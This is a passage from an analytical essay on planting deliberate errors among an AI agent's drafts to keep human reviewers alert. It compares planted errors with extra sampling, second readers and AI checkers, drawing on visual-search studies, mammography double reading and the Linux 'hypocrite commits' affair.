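
The agent's error rate hardly affects how many seeds are needed. Reaching 10% prevalence would take 109 seeds, or 111 if the agent were perfect. High prevalence takes many seeds because each one also lengthens the queue. Bursts would add even more items, 245 to reach 10%, because half of the extra items in a burst are clean.

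*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* used one probe for every three ordinary displays in its fourth experiment. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would need 333 planted errors.

### Seeds or more real drafts

Many teams review only a sample of an agent's work. On those teams, a reviewer with time for s more drafts could check real, unreviewed ones instead of drafts with planted errors.

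Let H₀ be the reviewer's catch rate without seeds and H₁ the catch rate with them. With seeds, the reviewer catches rNH₁ real errors. Without seeds, the reviewer checks N + s real drafts and catches r(N + s)H₀. Seeds therefore catch more real errors only if

H₁/H₀ − 1 > s/N.

The left side is the proportional gain in the catch rate and the right side is the seed ratio. If a team plants five seeds per 100 drafts, a catch rate of 60% has to rise above 63% for the gain to outweigh the time spent reviewing the seeds.

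The probes in the fourth experiment fail this test by a wide margin. They raised the overall catch rate for ordinary targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, a relative gain of 8%, at a seed ratio of 33%. Each student searched 150 ordinary displays, 30 of which had a target, and caught about 22 of the 30 with the help of 50 probes. If the student had searched 50 more ordinary displays instead of the probes, they would have caught about 27 of 40 targets at the 68.7% rate. This comparison slightly favors the probes because it counts searches rather than time, and students took about 5% longer over empty displays when there were probes.

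A reviewer who already catches 70% of errors can catch at most 43% more errors than before, so planting more than 43 seeds per 100 drafts can never beat extra sampling. A reviewer who catches only 30% has far more room to improve.

At low ratios, the answer depends on how far a few seeds shift the reviewer's criterion. None of the experiments described here measured that shift with errors this rare. Two rough calculations show how widely the answer could vary. Both start with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and receives 51 seeds per 1,000 drafts, which raises the share of drafts containing an error from 0.2% to 5%.

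In the image searches compared earlier, the criterion shifted by about 0.08 for every five percentage points of prevalence. If the reviewer's criterion fell by that much and sensitivity stayed the same, the catch rate would rise to 63%, just enough to make up for the 5% more work that the planted errors add. But the criterion probably shifts more per percentage point when errors are very rare. If the reviewer has a sensitivity of 2.5 and loosens the criterion by the full amount given by the ideal formula, the catch rate rises to 94%, which means 57% more errors caught for the same 5% more work.

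The break-even rule applies when the extra drafts contain errors as often as the others. If the team can pick riskier drafts, such as unusual refunds with twice the error rate, the gain from planted errors has to be twice as large to break even.

The rule also leaves out the value of planted errors for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Measurement takes far fewer planted errors than improving detection does. Adding 60 drafts with planted errors to 5,000 others increases the work by just over 1%, and even a small improvement in detection would be an added benefit.

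### When every draft already gets a review

If there are no unreviewed drafts, the spare hours can go towards a longer look at each draft or a second opinion on some of them. Suppose a second person reviews a share f of the drafts, misses errors independently of the first, and has the same catch rate H. The second person finds a share H of what the first missed in those drafts, so the number of errors caught rises by a proportion

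f(1 − H).

A second look is therefore worth less than a first look at a fresh draft, because the first reviewer has usually found the error already. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, 5% more time buys roughly the following:

| Use of the time | Gain in errors caught |
|---|---|
| Check unreviewed drafts | 5% |
| Spend longer on every draft | 3% |
| Get an independent second review of one draft in 20 | 2% |
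| Plant 51 seeds per 1,000 drafts | 5% to 57% |

The figure for longer looks comes from Lijo's model of steady search. It assumes that people spend the added time searching, and the "speeding ticket" experiments give some reason to doubt that. The figures for planted errors are the two guesses above, and they don't account for false alarms.

Even the laboratory probes compare fairly well with second reviews. An independent second look at a third of the displays would have raised the number of targets caught by about 10%, compared with 8% for the probes. If two people tend to miss the same targets, the probes could help more than a second look.

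### Catch trials against double screening

Chen and Howe compared planted targets directly with second readers. They hoped to improve on Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. If each image had one first reader instead of two, each reader would have half as many real images and could spend the freed time on "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target.

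In the first experiment, volunteers looked for a faint letter T on a noisy background. A T appeared in 4% of the images and a similar-looking L in another 4%. People could correct their answers. Under double screening, seven pairs of volunteers searched the images and other volunteers settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person searched each image, and catch trials, which are images with a planted T, raised the share of images containing a T from 4% to 44%. That takes about 71 catch trials per 100 real images. People got feedback only on the catch trials. Two other volunteers could then confirm or reject each reported T. Both systems therefore needed two people to agree before a report counted.

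The results for real images favoured catch trials slightly. Chen and Howe resampled their data many times and report the odds that one system was better than the other:

| Odds that the figure was higher with catch trials | Letters | Simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False-alarm rate | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

Odds of 9 to 1 mean a probability of about 90%, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard of proof. In both experiments, the odds were about 11 to 1 that catch trials had loosened the criterion.

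In the second experiment, the targets were pale disks with fuzzy edges, representing malignant tumours, and the harmless disks had sharp edges. People mistook background noise for these targets much more easily. Catch trials almost tripled the false-alarm rate, to about 20%, and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. Chen and Howe judged that rate too high for a screening service and declined to recommend a clinical trial.

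Equal workload here meant roughly equal numbers of images, but the time people took was not always equal. With letters, people spent 22.8 seconds on images they judged empty when there were catch trials, and 13.5 seconds under double screening. A rough calculation from the average response times suggests that the first readers' total time was about the same under both systems. With the simulated tumours, the catch-trial readers needed around 30% less time but were less accurate about healthy images.

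The volunteers were mostly students, and there were only 14 first readers in each experiment. But this is the right comparison for an organisation that already pays for two reviewers. One reader with many planted targets caught about as many real ones as two readers without them, perhaps more. That reader also raised more false alarms, and many more when clean images looked suspicious. An agent's correct drafts will often look suspicious too, because a correct refund for an odd order can look wrong at first sight.

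### Whether two people miss the same errors

Adding a second reader helped little in the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, and that a pair did no better than its better member. Others describe the same result as a small reduction in misses. Both can be true, because a pair that only matches its better member still misses fewer targets than the two members do on average.

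Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips got much better results in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*. Their volunteers looked for a cancerous mass that the researchers had pasted into real mammograms. Each low-prevalence session had 1,000 images, 20 of them with a cancer, and people could correct their answers. When two people sat at one screen and agreed on an answer, they missed 2.5% of the cancers, compared with 7.5% for people working alone. In another group, people worked in separate rooms, and the researchers counted a cancer as found if either person reported it. This reduced the miss rate from 6.5% to zero.

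A result of zero is close to what independence predicts. If two people each miss 6.5% of targets independently, both miss the same one 0.4% of the time, or about once in this experiment's 240 chances. The pairs at a shared screen missed about six. They had to agree on when to stop looking as well as on the answer, which may be why they lost part of the benefit of a second person. A review team that wants second opinions should probably collect them separately.

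The targets in these two groups were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. In another experiment, with several kinds of mass, individuals missed 17% of the cancers. Pairs in separate rooms missed 7.5% when both people saw the images in the same order and 4.2% when one saw them in reverse, though this difference could be due to chance. If the two readers' misses had been independent, pairs would have missed about 3%. Pairing therefore still helped a great deal, but the two readers missed more of the same cancers when the targets were harder to recognise.

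*Errors in visual search* suggests why. People missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look would often find them, but they missed some faint targets repeatedly. If each reviewer misses a random 20% of errors, two reviewers will both miss only 4%. If the same 20% are too hard for everyone, adding reviewers won't help catch them. An agent that has stopped making obvious mistakes may leave mostly these harder errors.

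Figures from real screening programmes lie between these extremes. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms of 99,013 women and a second read them again without knowing the first result. The second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false positives from 2,312 to 2,842. Doubling the reading therefore found 13% more cancers, with six to seven more false positives for each extra cancer. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a smaller gain among 28,636 women, from 137 cancers to 148.

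In the larger study, the first reader found one cancer per 161 mammograms, while the second found an additional one per about 1,200. Because a first review finds much more than a second, a team with unreviewed drafts should usually review those before it reviews anything twice.

Second reviews have one advantage over seeds for measuring catch rates, because they use the agent's real errors. Suppose two reviewers, working separately, each find six errors, four of which are the same. The second reviewer caught four of the first reviewer's six, which suggests a catch rate of two-thirds and a total of about nine errors. Eight are known, so both reviewers missed about one. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. At two errors a week, it would also take months to collect enough of them.

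### AI as the second reader

Hospitals tried software as a second reader long before current AI. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a trial from 2006 and 2007 in which software marked suspicious spots for a single reader. Single readers using the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and pairs of readers found 7.06. The single readers recalled 3.9% of women for more tests, compared with 3.4% for the pairs, so replacing the second reader with software led to more false alarms.

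*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. The tests ran between March and June 2026, so newer models may score higher. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, or four cents per error caught. Refine.ink, a commercial service, cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors, including some that the other systems missed.

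Running the same model three times found nothing new, but combining 11 different systems raised the total to 93 of the 100 errors. The systems still tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed the same one about once in 6,500, but they all missed seven of the 100. In all seven cases, somebody had deleted information from the paper instead of changing it.

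Litvak did not measure false alarms, though checking them could take many hours. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments. Some of the other 441 may describe real faults in the original papers, but a person would have to read them all to find out.

Better instructions alone don't fix AI checkers' weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues found that new wording, voting among several answers and automatic tuning of the instructions changed how readily AI checkers objected to medical notes, but didn't make them usefully better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. It helped to have the checker first list every fact in the conversation between doctor and patient, then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper version, which did everything in a single request, flagged 36.9% of notes with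 a missing fact and 6.2% of complete notes. A support desk could do the same by listing what the order record and the refund policy require and checking the draft for each item.

These rates are low, but such a checker could still change a reviewer's task. If it screened 1,000 drafts, two of which were missing something important, and performed as the first version did on medical notes, it would flag about 27 clean drafts and, on average, 0.5 faulty ones. Errors would then make up 1.8% of the flagged drafts, nine times their share in the whole queue. To reach nearly the same prevalence by planting, the team would need to plant about 16 errors. The flagged errors are also real, so nobody has to create them or make sure they are removed before the drafts go out.

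But the AI checker misses three-quarters of the faulty drafts, so reviewers should spend some of the saved time on a random sample of the drafts it doesn't flag. An AI checker therefore works better alongside human review than in place of it, at least for omissions.

### False alarms and the labour of making seeds

Creating a planted error takes longer than reviewing one, and not every attempt succeeds. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in these notes appeared in more than one place. When they deliberately left a trace, 114 of 151 attempts passed. Litvak discarded a first set of errors because AI models found them too easily.

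A time budget with made-up but plausible figures shows how this extra work affects the comparison with extra sampling. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 checks 1,000 drafts, two of them faulty, along with 51 seeds. Each draft or seed takes two minutes to review, and each false alarm takes up five minutes of a colleague's time. A seed takes ten minutes to make and check, but six reviewers use the same one. The last column shows how many errors the reviewer would catch by spending the same total time on unreviewed drafts, without seeds.

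| Catch rate, before and after seeds | Extra errors caught | Extra false alarms | Total time | Errors caught in unreviewed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% → 53% | 0.84 | 7 | 3.7 hours | 0.02 |
| 60% → 94% | 0.68 | 161 | 16.5 hours | 0.58 |
| 60% → 63% | 0.06 | 3 | 3.4 hours | 0.12 |

The first two rows assume that the reviewer's criterion adjusts fully to the new prevalence, and the third assumes the small shift estimated earlier. Planting errors works best when the reviewer has become so strict that they report almost nothing. Loosening that reviewer's criterion adds few false alarms, and having them review more drafts would achieve little because they would miss most of the errors in those too.

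For the reviewer who already catches 60%, a full adjustment brings so many false alarms that seeds do only slightly better than extra sampling, and with a small adjustment they do worse. If each seed served only one reviewer, extra sampling would do better in both cases. The second row's false-alarm rate of 17% is high but close to the 20% in Chen and Howe's experiment with simulated tumours.

Before planting errors on this scale, a team can estimate which row applies to it. It can plant a few errors to see whether the catch rate is nearer 11% or 60%, and check the reviewers' past reports to see how often they raise false alarms.

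The false-alarm figures would be lower if seeds mainly guided attention, as the probes seemed to do, instead of loosening the criterion.

### Seeds that escape

A projected image of a bomb disappears when the screener dismisses it, but someone has to remove real explosives after a test. In January 2010, Slovak police planted some in passenger luggage at Poprad-Tatry Airport to test sniffer dogs. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* reports the interior ministry's account that a handler removed one package, was called to another job and forgot the other. A passenger then unknowingly carried about 90 grams of the explosive RDX to Dublin in his bag.

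Irish police learned of this days later. According to RTÉ, the police sealed off his flat, the army removed the explosive, and neighbouring homes and businesses were evacuated. Two streets stayed closed for about an hour. Fox News (2015) reports that the police detained the man and released him soon afterwards.

Irish and Slovak officials disagreed about what had been planted. HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* reports that Irish officials described nine bomb components in the bags of nine passengers, while Slovak officials described two packages on one man's bag, one of them a dummy. A complete record of the planted items would have made the dispute easy to settle, and might have shown that one package was still missing.

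A review queue therefore needs a daily count of seeds as well as an automatic block on them. At the end of each day, software should match the seeds that went into the queue against those that came out. If any are missing, planting should stop until someone finds them.

The more errors are planted, the more reliable the block has to be. A reviewer who sees 2,200 planted errors a year and misses a quarter of them approves 550. If the block fails once in 1,000 times, one of these gets through about every two years. If it fails once in 50, 11 get through every year. The same reviewer would approve about 22 of the agent's own errors a year if the agent's error rate were 0.2%, so the less reliable block could increase the number of errors that get through by half.

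### Consent and trust

Planted errors can do damage even when none gets through. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to test the review process. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that the researchers used false identities.

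The following April, people at the university submitted more dubious changes, and the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned its contributions. In a message reproduced in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*, someone on the maintainers' side asked what they were supposed to think of the new changes, given the earlier ones. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes the faulty submissions as partly intentional and partly not. Once people know someone is secretly testing them, they have trouble telling an honest mistake from another test.

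The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board then re-examined all the known changes by the paper's authors that the kernel had already accepted. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel. The project still took up reviewers' time and damaged their trust. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for the "concerns and extra work" that the project had caused. In an earlier letter, the researchers said it was a mistake not to have found a way to consult the community and get permission.

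An employer can ask reviewers for permission much more easily than an outsider can. It can tell them that some drafts will contain planted errors, what will happen to their scores and who will see them, without revealing which drafts have the errors. Telling reviewers need not spoil the effect, since Chen and Howe's volunteers knew about the catch trials.

Another risk is that reviewers who know about the seeds won't report the real errors they catch. With 51 seeds among 1,000 drafts, about 96% of the errors a reviewer sees are planted. A reviewer who finds a $5,000 refund to the wrong account could reasonably guess it is a test and reject it without telling anyone, even though a real error of that size might mean the agent is about to repeat it. None of the experiments described here tested whether people respond this way. The message that follows each seed helps if reviewers know that an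 error without one is real and must be reported.
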